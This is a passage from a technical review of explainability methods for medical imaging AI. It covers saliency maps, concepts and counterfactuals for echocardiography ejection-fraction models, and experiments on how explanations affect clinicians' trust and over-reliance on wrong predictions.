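Ejection fraction (EF) is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

$$\text{EF} = \frac{\text{EDV} - \text{ESV}}{\text{EDV}}$$

EDV is the chamber's volume when it is full, and ESV is its volume when it has contracted. With volumes of 120 ml and 60 ml, the ejection fraction is 50%. If another patient's chamber shrinks only from 120 ml to 90 ml, the ejection fraction is 25%, well below the 40% that doctors treat as a strong sign of heart failure. Saliency maps for the full and contracted frames could highlight the chamber in both patients. The maps would correctly show that the chamber mattered, but not that one heart emptied by half and the other by a quarter.

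The size of the highlighted area doesn't help much either. Ultrasound shows an area, from which software estimates the volume. *EchoLVFM* (2026) uses this approximation, where $A$ is the chamber's area and $L$ its length:

$$V = \frac{8}{3\pi}\,\frac{A^2}{L}$$

If a heart chamber's length stays the same as it contracts, its area shrinks by 29% in a patient with an ejection fraction of 50% and by 13% in a patient with one of 25%. A chamber that fills eight cells of a 7 × 7 saliency map would lose about two cells in the first patient and one in the second.

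Many maps also discard the sign of each value, which is the best clue that the model is comparing two moments. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and other maps show only absolute values. In the patient with volumes of 120 ml and 60 ml, one extra millilitre in the full chamber raises the ejection fraction by about 0.4 percentage points, while one extra millilitre in the contracted chamber lowers it by about 0.8. A map with signs could show these opposite effects.

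Thomas, Cao and colleagues, in *EchoNarrator*, describe heatmaps that highlight the ventricle as "clinically correct but not meaningful". *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) attributes its model's 89% accuracy to motion cues in ultrasound video, but still relies on Grad-CAM heatmaps to show where the evidence is. These heatmaps can't establish that the valve's motion mattered rather than its shape.

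Researchers can test whether a model uses motion by repeating one frame throughout a heart video, which keeps the anatomy but removes the movement. A model that measures how much the heart empties should then estimate an ejection fraction near zero. If the estimate hardly changes from the original video, the model probably relies on the heart's appearance. Appearance could predict ejection fraction reasonably well, because enlarged hearts often pump poorly. But a video of a motionless heart is unlike anything in the training data, so an odd estimate would be harder to interpret than an unchanged one.

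### The right place but not the right moment

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a convolutional network and a transformer that estimate ejection fraction from 32-frame clips. They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and a method that combines attention with gradients for the transformer, and scored random maps the same way to measure chance. The share of highlighted cells inside the traced ventricle was 4.20 times chance for the convolutional network and 3.55 times for the transformer, so the models looked fairly similar.

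The researchers then replaced the ventricle in every frame with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. As a control, they made the same edit to an area of the same size outside the ventricle. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate six times as much as the control edit did, but the transformer's only twice as much. In 62% of videos, the transformer's estimate hardly changed when they replaced either the ventricle or the area outside it that the transformer's map highlighted. For the convolutional network, this happened in 13% of videos, and most of this difference between the models did not show in the overlap scores.

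Han and Kim acknowledge that if a model followed the heart muscle around the chamber instead of the chamber itself, the edit test would wrongly count it as not using the ventricle.

The maps located the ventricle but not the moments when it was full and contracted. The two traced frames show those moments and define the ejection fraction, yet they received 0.985 times the heat they would have received if it were spread evenly over the clip.

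This doesn't necessarily make the map wrong. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two traced frames, the estimate changed no more than with the control edit (0.0173 compared with 0.0182 on a scale from 0 to 1). The other 30 frames were intact, and those just before and after a traced frame show almost the same heart. As in the three-lesion problem, no single frame is decisive when its neighbours contain the same evidence. Researchers who edited only those two frames would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the ventricle.

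The result on timing seems to apply only to the transformer, the less accurate model, with an average error of 6.8 percentage points compared with 4.7 for the other model. The score may also be too strict. Heat on a frame next to a traced one counts as a miss, and so does heat on the full heart in a second beat. A fairer score would accept any frame close to a full or contracted heart. Grad-CAM would do poorly even on that test, because the convolutional network's last layer has only four time positions for the 32 frames, or one for every eight. Its map is therefore as coarse in time as in space.

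### Steady maps and unstable maps

Noh and Chan trained networks to outline the left ventricle in EchoNet-Dynamic and measured how the networks' saliency maps change from frame to frame. One was a 2D U-Net that processes each frame separately. The others were recurrent networks that combine five frames, taken 1, 4, 6, 8 or 10 frames apart, to outline the ventricle in the middle frame. All were about equally accurate, with Dice overlap of 0.91 to 0.92.

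They computed Grad-CAM maps for 2,552 test samples, probably two per video, and scored each five-frame sequence with four metrics:

- **Consistency:** the correlation between successive maps.
- **Centre movement:** how far the map's centre of mass moves between frames.
- **Heat in the chamber:** the share of the heat that falls inside the ventricle.
- **Overlap over time:** the IoU of the hottest areas in successive maps, where the hottest area is the top 20% of values.

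The ranges cover the five frame spacings:

| Source of the map | Consistency | Centre movement (pixels) | Heat in the chamber | Overlap over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, before combining frames | 0.09–0.18 | 19.9–22.8 | 0.11–0.29 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Recurrent networks, after combining frames | 0.19–0.31 | 11.1–15.1 | 0.04–0.20 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Recurrent networks, late layer | 0.92–1.00 | 0.4–1.7 | 0.68–0.91 | 0.73–0.91 |
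| 2D U-Net, last layer | 0.89–0.99 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |

The late maps look far better, but Noh and Chan warn that the metrics can't distinguish evidence that changes over time from an unstable explanation. Both lower the correlation. For example, a heart chamber might cover a fifth of the image when full and contract with an ejection fraction of 50%, without changing length. If the maps filled the chamber evenly and followed it perfectly, the correlation between the first and last maps would be 0.81 and their IoU would be 0.71. Maps that stayed fixed on the full chamber would score 1 on both, although they would no longer match the heart.

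The 2D U-Net is a useful control because it has no information about motion. Its maps still have a consistency of 0.99 for neighbouring frames, because the frames look alike. For frames ten apart, it falls to 0.89. The score therefore partly measures how far the heart has moved, and a high value doesn't show that a model uses temporal information.

The low scores in the intermediate layers are harder to explain. Even between neighbouring frames, the centre of the early maps moved about 20 pixels, though the heart had hardly moved. The same encoder processes every frame, so two nearly identical frames should produce nearly identical feature maps. Most of the movement probably comes from the gradients. These can differ because the recurrent layer treats the first frame of a sequence differently from the last. The movement might reflect how the network uses the frames, or it might be noise.

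Giving the network the same frame five times would remove the heart's motion, so any remaining movement in the map must come from the frame's place in the sequence. Researchers could then hide the highlighted area at each position in the sequence to test whether that area affects the outline. Noh and Chan suggest comparing the maps with an independent measure of the heart's motion, such as optical flow, which tracks how each part of the image moves.

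The comparison between layers is also uneven. The intermediate maps come from one run and all explain the outline of the middle frame, while the late maps come from five runs and each explains the outline of its own frame. The late maps' high overlap with the chamber is unsurprising too, since a late layer of a network that outlines the chamber is close to producing that outline.

Rewarding steady saliency maps during training could make them worse, as happened with outlines of the heart. In *Echocardiography Segmentation with Enforced Temporal Consistency* (2021), forcing the outlines to change smoothly raised the average error in ejection fraction by 0.5 percentage points. For a U-Net, the error rose from 2.7 to 3.8. Smoothing flattened the peaks at the moments that matter most, when the heart is full and when it is contracted.

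### Scoring frames and intervals

Some models score each moment of a scan. *EchoGNN* (Mokhtari, Tsang and colleagues, 2022) estimates ejection fraction from 64 frames of 2D ultrasound. It gives every frame, and every pair of frames, a weight between 0 and 1 and uses these weights to compute its answer. In 1,173 of 1,277 test videos, the weights followed the heartbeat and were highest between the moments when the heart chamber was contracted and when it was full. Estimates of when those moments occurred, based on the weights, were off by about four frames on average. In the other videos, the weights were spread more evenly, and the chamber was often cut off or the view unusually enlarged. Mokhtari and colleagues propose treating evenly spread weights as a sign that an expert should look at the video.

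The paper describes the weights as learned without direct labels for the two moments, but an earlier training step used those labels to teach the network to give the two frames higher weights. The good timing is therefore partly a result of that training. A low weight is also weak evidence that a frame didn't matter, because the network mixes information between frames both before and after it assigns the weights.

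Storing a weight for every pair of frames takes a lot of memory. A 64-frame video has 4,032 pairs, counting both directions, and a 128-frame video has 16,256. The researchers consider this acceptable for short heart videos but not for long ones. The weights also don't show where in a frame the evidence is, so the researchers recommend adding a pixel-level map.

For a model without such weights, researchers could replace each interval of consecutive frames and record how the answer changes. A 32-frame clip has 528 possible intervals, so testing them all would take about four and a half minutes at half a second per run. Testing every interval separately in each of 4,096 blocks of a volume would take more than two million runs, or over 12 days. Testing a few organs during a few meaningful phases, such as the heart's filling and emptying, would be more practical.

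Judging the timing also requires a reference. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, had experts mark the important time segments in 20 ECG recordings. Similar marks on moving scans would make it possible to test whether an explanation highlights the right time segments.

### Concepts that describe motion

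Motion is easier to explain with concepts than with heat maps, because many standard heart measurements already describe change. For example, two hearts could both shrink from 120 ml to 60 ml, and so have the same ejection fraction, but one could refill in 0.2 seconds and the other in 0.4. An explanation that uses filling rate as a concept can express this difference (an average of 300 versus 150 ml per second), which a heat map can't do.

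Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, fitted concept vectors for such measurements using cine MRI, which records the heart repeatedly through a beat. For each person, the model received outlines of the heart in three slices at 50 time points. This input is closer to 4D than an ultrasound video, but it doesn't include a complete volume or the original images. The model detected coronary artery disease with an AUC of 0.78.

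To define each concept, the researchers took the 1,000 people with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest from a separate group of 5,000 without the disease. They then calculated the share of 500 test cases in which moving towards the concept raised the disease score:

| Concept | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% |
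| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% |
| Low filling rate when the upper chambers contract | 58.2% |

The model seems to respond more consistently to how fast the heart fills than to how much blood it pumps. But the study doesn't report a comparison with random directions, which can also get high scores. The concepts also overlap, since a heart that pumps weakly may fill slowly. Fitting the vector for filling rate among people with the same ejection fraction would help separate the two.

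A decoder can also turn a shift along a concept vector back into a moving outline, which is a good way to check what the vector means. When Clough and colleagues did this for the peak ejection rate, the ventricle's contraction visibly changed. The method worked only with outlines, though. A version trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.81, but its reconstructions were too blurry to interpret.

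*Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (Janik, Dodd and colleagues, 2021) also used cine MRI, from 100 patients in the public ACDC collection. The network outlined the heart in one 2D slice at a time, taken when the heart was full or contracted, so it never received any motion and the study is evidence about still images. For concepts, the team grouped similar image fragments into 65 clusters instead of asking doctors. A cluster's scores for four heart conditions and healthy hearts differed by only 3.4% on average. The researchers suggest that the concepts reflect anatomy rather than disease because the network learned from outlines without diagnoses.

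#### Volumes without a scale

A concept bottleneck for ejection fraction seems easy to build, because the formula needs only two volumes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a transformer to produce a volume for each moment of an ultrasound video. They used the largest value as the full volume and the smallest as the contracted volume, then calculated ejection fraction with the formula. The average error was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 of a model that predicted ejection fraction directly.

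The model's volume estimates were far too small, at 1.6 to 2.0 ml for every full ventricle and 0.6 to 1.4 ml for every contracted one, when the true averages were 92 and 44 ml. Training on ejection fraction alone couldn't correct the scale, because ejection fraction is a ratio, and volumes of 2 ml and 1 ml give the same 50% as 120 ml and 60 ml. A doctor who changed the full volume from 2 ml to the true 120 ml but left the contracted volume at 1 ml would get an ejection fraction of 99%.

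When the researchers also trained the model on the true volumes, its average error for the full ventricle fell from 90 to 26 ml. The error in ejection fraction rose slightly, from 6.9 to 7.3 points, compared with 9.1 points for predicting the same value for everyone. The predicted volumes still varied only half as much as the real ones. Han and Kim suspect this is because software resizes every video to the same number of pixels, which removes the physical scale. If lengths are 15% too large, the volume is about 52% too large.

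The volume curve is still a promising explanation because it shows the model's estimate of how the heart empties and refills. It would be safer to display it as a percentage of the full volume unless the model has learned from volumes in millilitres. The points between the extremes also need to be tested separately, because training used only the curve's largest and smallest values. This did not constrain the rest of the curve to match the heart's actual changes in volume, so a filling rate calculated from it could be wrong.

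#### Outlines and written descriptions

An outline in every frame lets a doctor check the evidence directly. *Lightweight and Interpretable Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction Estimation using Mobile U-Net* (2023) shows its outlines as a video for this purpose. But calculating ejection fraction from outlined volumes may be less accurate than predicting it directly. The difference was small in *Light-weight spatio-temporal graphs for segmentation and ejection fraction prediction in cardiac ultrasound* (2022). *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) argues that explicit outlines do not improve a learned estimate of ejection fraction.

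Thomas and colleagues use software to measure properties from outlines, such as the movement of seven wall segments, and a language model to describe them in sentences. On 48 ultrasound videos, a second language model judged 80% of the properties correct, compared with 67% for a general medical model. The explanations still averaged about 0.9 contradictions and 1.3 missing properties each.

The text and the ejection fraction both come from the outline, so an error in the outline can make both wrong. But the ejection fraction isn't calculated from the text. Even if the text correctly describes one wall segment as barely moving, that doesn't show that this segment lowered the estimate. Moving only that segment's outline and recalculating the ejection fraction would show how much the segment contributed.

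Sparse autoencoders might find motion concepts that nobody has named. *CADENCE* (2026) applies one to a foundation model for ECG signals, where features can relate to phases of the heartbeat. An ECG has no images, so this is only weak evidence of what the method might find in moving scans.

### Counterfactual heartbeats

A counterfactual video can show a change in motion directly. *D'ARTAGNAN* (Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2022) generates ultrasound videos of the same patient's heart with a different ejection fraction. Its twin network has one branch for the observed patient and one for the altered patient. Both branches receive the original video and the same random noise, so anatomy and image style carry over. Training rewarded the network for producing altered videos that looked real and had the requested ejection fraction, as estimated by another network.

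The researchers generated 100 versions of each altered video and kept the one whose ejection fraction was closest to the target. The average error was still 15.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the network redrew a video with its original ejection fraction. A 15.7-point error is too large for careful tests, since a video meant to show 50% could easily show 35%.

*Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis* (2023) reports a much closer match, with an $R^2$ 0.38 higher than D'ARTAGNAN's 0.51. In one example, an ejection fraction of 29% became an estimated 64%. Experts recognised only 43% of the altered videos as generated, but they also mistook 36% of the real videos for generated ones.

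That model starts from a single frame and the desired ejection fraction. The frame shows the patient's anatomy but not how the heart moves, so the model has to fill in typical motion learned from other patients. If one wall segment barely moved in the original video, it could move normally in the altered one, even if the requested change had nothing to do with that segment.

The ejection fraction also doesn't determine how the heart moves. A contracted volume of 90 ml instead of 60 ml could mean that the whole wall moves weakly or that one part doesn't move at all. These patterns suggest different diseases, and a diagnostic model might give different outputs for them. A better counterfactual method would let the user set the motion of each wall segment.

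None of these generators explains a diagnostic model by itself. Reynaud and colleagues ask what the patient's scan would look like under different conditions, and *EchoLVFM*, which generates a video in one step, describes its work as synthesis. Researchers could still use the videos to audit a diagnostic model, as they could with simulated brain scans, using a copy redrawn without changes as the control.

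### Contrast uptake, blood flow and brain activity

Results from heart ultrasound may not carry over to other scans that change over time, because the important change can take a different form. In contrast-enhanced MRI, the tissue stays in place while its brightness changes. For example, two breast lesions might both rise in brightness from 100 to 200 on the first scan after the injection. By the last scan, one has fallen to 150, a pattern called washout that raises suspicion of cancer, while the other has risen to 250. A heat map could highlight both lesions equally. A useful counterfactual would keep the first two scans and change only the later ones, so that any change in the model's output came from the washout. This would not change the output of the breast model of Müller-Franzes and colleagues, because it never receives the later scans.

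4D flow MRI records the speed and direction of blood in every voxel throughout the heartbeat. A saliency map that highlights the aorta would not show whether the model responded to fast flow or to blood leaking backwards through a valve. Reversing the flow direction in the data while keeping the speed the same would test this.

Functional MRI records a volume of the brain every second or so to follow changes in blood oxygen. Models often use how closely the signals of two regions rise and fall together. The two signals might move in step in one person and in opposition in another, even though each signal varies by the same amount in both people. A saliency map would highlight the same two regions in both people. Researchers could test whether the timing matters by shifting one region's signal by a few seconds, which would change the relationship between the signals but leave each one almost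 the same.

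## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A useful explanation should make clinicians more likely to accept a model's correct outputs and to reject its wrong ones. Overall accuracy can't show whether it does both. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 scans. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. If the doctor always reaches the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong answer, and a wrong diagnosis after rejecting a correct one, correct diagnoses rise from 78 to 84. But the doctor also accepts more wrong answers, 7 instead of 4. Accepting wrong answers too readily is called over-reliance or automation bias, and researchers can measure it only if they include cases where the model is wrong.

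Few studies do. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people assessed explanations of medical imaging models. In 33 of them, ten or fewer people took part. The table shows what the studies found when they measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
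|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the studies compared explained AI with no AI, so the improvements in decisions they report include the effect of the AI's prediction as well as that of the explanation. This makes the results for explanations look better than they are.

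### Trust and preference

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. They rated a box around the finding plus a written report above the other explanations. But across all the explanation methods, half of them trusted false diagnoses. That figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused this trust, since physicians may also trust false diagnoses that come without one.

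Explanations don't always raise clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how closely 3D heat maps on brain MRI matched their own judgement, which measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

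Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, asked five experienced gastroenterologists about explanations of a network that sorts 2D endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. Three liked the Grad-CAM maps, three liked the TCAV scores, and two liked separate heat maps for each concept. Asked to choose, one doctor picked Grad-CAM, one picked a display of typical images with their concepts, one said it depended on the purpose, one wanted several methods together, and one wanted no explanations during procedures. These answers don't show that gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations, although Ud Din and colleagues cite the study for that claim. The study also didn't test whether any of the explanations improved diagnosis.

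The concept-based analysis was still useful for developers, because it showed that the network used the endoscope's insertion tube, or a green inset picture from a device that tracks the endoscope, to recognise normal images. Neither is a sign of a healthy bowel. The doctor who wanted no explanations in the clinic considered these displays helpful for developing models.

Time savings are as hard to interpret as preferences. Radiologists reported taking an average of 13 minutes to interpret a CT and write the report with *NV-Reason-CT*, compared with 26 minutes without it. They could copy and edit the model's draft, so much of the saving may come from typing less. It could also come from checking less, and the paper calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

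### When the model is wrong

The two largest experiments with detailed results used 2D chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the first, a JAMA study led by Sarah Jabbour. In that study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They had the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results as well as the X-ray. Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw image-based explanations.

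Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of prediction:

| Prediction | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by about eleven points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't show that they do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, although the drop was larger without explanations. For an explanation to help, Jabbour says, "the clinician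 has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A heat map in an odd place helps only if the clinician notices it and works out that the prediction may be wrong.

Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, and the advice was wrong for two of them. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the region the advice was based on. Others saw a global explanation, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the diagnosis.

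| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice (an average of 19 seconds instead of 23) and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was correct. Their ratings of its usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

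The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show that boxes are better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good AI system. A real saliency map would often be less precise, so the results show how a convincing explanation can affect decisions, but not how Grad-CAM would affect them.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions, again with hand-made explanations. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores. In an eye-tracking study they cite, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. In a third study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and became less accurate than they had been with the simplest version of the AI.

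Explanations can also have no effect. When researchers gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review not limited to imaging, reports that explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

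### Experiments on CT, MRI and PET-CT

The best evidence on MRI comes from a study, reported by Ud Din and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They read them first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad saliency map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The extra 0.8 points with the map were not statistically significant and could have come from looking at the scan again. When surgeons changed a decision because of the map, they changed it for the worse 31% of the time. The review nevertheless counts the study as a positive result for explanations, based on the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.

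In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) had ten radiologists each stage three patients with lung cancer using whole-body volumes. PET-CT combines a CT scan with a map of how much radioactive sugar each tissue absorbs, and staging describes how far a cancer has spread. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own answer, saw an AI recommendation and then saw an explanation. They could revise their answer after each step. The explanation was a heat map for the first patient, a plot of high-level concepts for the second and a decision tree for the third. A radiologist had prepared all the recommendations and explanations by hand and altered one recommendation per participant to create a disagreement.

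The radiologists said all three kinds of explanation would make them more likely to adopt the system. Six ranked the heat map first, and most ranked the concept plot last. But across roughly 30 readings, only one radiologist changed the stage they had assigned after seeing an explanation.

These results need some caution. All ten participants co-authored the paper. The explanations always came in the same order, which may have affected the rankings. To test usefulness, the researchers checked whether ratings were above 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale, so even a 2 counted as evidence that an explanation was useful. The study also included only ten altered recommendations, too few to show whether explanations help radiologists reject errors.

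*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the improvement could come from seeing the images a second time. A heat map over a tumour also shows the reader where the model found something, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction. The maps missed or barely marked a lesion in only three to five cases, so the study provides little evidence of how radiologists respond to a bad map.

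### Concepts, counterfactuals and similar cases

Concept explanations have had some success on prostate MRI. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists found saliency maps hard to understand and untrustworthy, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion study, such maps did not help them detect lesions. In a third study, seven radiologists given interactive concept-based explanations reportedly scored lesions more accurately on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. The studies are small and differ in design, so the advantage may not come from the concepts alone.

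The clearest evidence that explanations can improve clinicians' accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone comes from 2D skin images. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The average gain was statistically significant, but accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. These averages also don't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong predictions.

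In a randomised study, 118 people found counterfactual images more satisfying and easier to understand than two saliency methods, and trusted them more. Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous evaluation in their review and count its participants among the review's 861 clinicians, but the participants were not medical experts. Nobody in these studies made a diagnosis from a counterfactual CT or MRI volume; the radiologist who rated COGENT's altered CT scans judged whether the edits looked more or less malignant.

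The only two studies in the review with a positive safety result made clinicians compare alternatives. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think harder than looking at a highlighted area does. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and anything that slowed the clinicians down might have had a similar effect.

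### Three views of what explanations are for

Researchers disagree about whether these results call for better testing of explanations, for different models, or for less reliance on explanations altogether.

#### Tested maps can find errors

A map can be useful even if it doesn't improve the average diagnosis, because it can expose a fault that affects thousands of patients. For example, an attention map led researchers to the ECG electrodes behind one of Sybil's risk scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends that radiologists report implausible model behaviour to developers.

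Some researchers want to use heat maps in the same way for individual patients. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, four models that classify bowel polyps on 2D endoscopy images were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists to doubt a prediction on breast ultrasound when the highlighted area lay outside the tumour.

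This advice may not carry over to other tasks. When a model classifies a known polyp, the image always contains a lesion for the map to highlight, but a model that searches a chest X-ray for disease can raise a false alarm where there is no lesion. Chapagai and colleagues found that the share of heat inside the chest was a poor guide to such errors. Radiologists can also misuse maps by trusting whichever one matches their own reading. If Grad-CAM highlights a lung mass and another method highlights the edge of the image, choosing Grad-CAM because it looks right defeats the purpose of the check.

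#### High-stakes models should be interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in a 2019 paper that urged researchers to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She mainly argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because one that matched it on every input would make the original model unnecessary. Wherever the explanation doesn't match, it is wrong, and the user can't tell when. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

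The argument about faithfulness is strong but harder to act on for scans than for a table of blood results. Even a concept bottleneck model gets its concept scores from an ordinary neural network, and the one Tushar and colleagues built for lung nodules ranked malignant nodules no better than size alone.

An interpretable model doesn't necessarily prevent over-reliance either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which concept scores and comparisons with typical examples raised confidence in both wrong and correct predictions. In the PET-CT study, no radiologist changed a stage after seeing the decision tree. Rudin could fairly reply that six clinicians and a mock decision tree are weak evidence, and that an exact explanation at least lets a careful reader check how the model reached its prediction.

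#### Validation should come first

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods offer a "false hope" of explaining decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a lung highlighted on a saliency map has to guess what the model found there, and will tend to assume it found what the doctor would have looked for, which gives the doctor unjustified reassurance. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend relying on thorough validation in varied groups of patients, much as doctors use drugs that have passed trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. They still think explanations can help developers examine a model's overall behaviour.

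Validation measures how often a model is right in the patients tested, but not whether it is right about the particular patient a doctor is treating. It can also miss a shortcut the model learned at the training hospital if the same shortcut works at the test hospitals. Explanations can help researchers choose what to test. If an explanation highlights ECG electrodes, for example, researchers can collect scans without them and test the model on those.

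The experiments support the claim that explanations of single cases are a poor safeguard, but it is less clear whether they make matters worse. Physicians agreed with wrong advice faster when it came with a box, yet the biased model did slightly less damage with explanations than without. Until a particular explanation has passed a test with wrong predictions, a hospital has more reason to rely on validation than on the explanation.

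### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats most AI software that diagnoses disease from scans as high-risk. Developers must make its output clear enough for hospitals to interpret and supply instructions that describe its accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and, as Baskerville and colleagues note, disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't require a heat map or any other particular kind of explanation. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

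### A trial that would separate the three views

A fair trial would show radiologists the same CT volumes and the same predictions and change only the explanation. Using a concept bottleneck model for everyone would make this possible, since it can be explained through its concepts or with a heat map. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to five groups:

- **Prediction only:** the model's answer and its confidence.
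- **Tested map:** a saliency map that has passed faithfulness tests on this model.
- **Sham map:** a plausible map that has nothing to do with the prediction.
- **Concepts:** the concept scores and how much each one added to the answer.
- **Validation results:** how often the model was right in similar patients.

The sham map would show whether radiologists respond to the information in an explanation or just to having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control, shuffling the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. In a trial with sham maps, participants should agree beforehand that some explanations may be false, and no real patient's care should depend on their answers.

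Each radiologist would record a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's answer. With 40 correct and 10 wrong predictions, errors would be common enough to measure without making the radiologists distrust every prediction. Half of the errors should come from a shortcut outside the nodule, which a faithful map could reveal, and half from misjudging the nodule itself, in which case even a faithful map would look normal.

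If tested maps help radiologists find errors, those who see them should reject more shortcut errors than those who see sham maps. If interpretable design is the best approach, the concept group should do best, particularly on misjudged nodules. If explanations mainly give false reassurance, the map and concept groups should accept more wrong predictions than the prediction-only group, while the group shown validation results should not.

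The trial would have to be much larger than most existing studies. Suppose radiologists normally reject 25% of wrong predictions and an explanation raises this to 40%. Detecting the difference with 80% power requires about 150 decisions on wrong predictions in each group, if every decision is independent. But decisions by the same radiologist tend to be similar. If each radiologist sees ten wrong predictions and the correlation between decisions by the same radiologist is 0.1, each group needs about 29 radiologists, or 145 across five groups.

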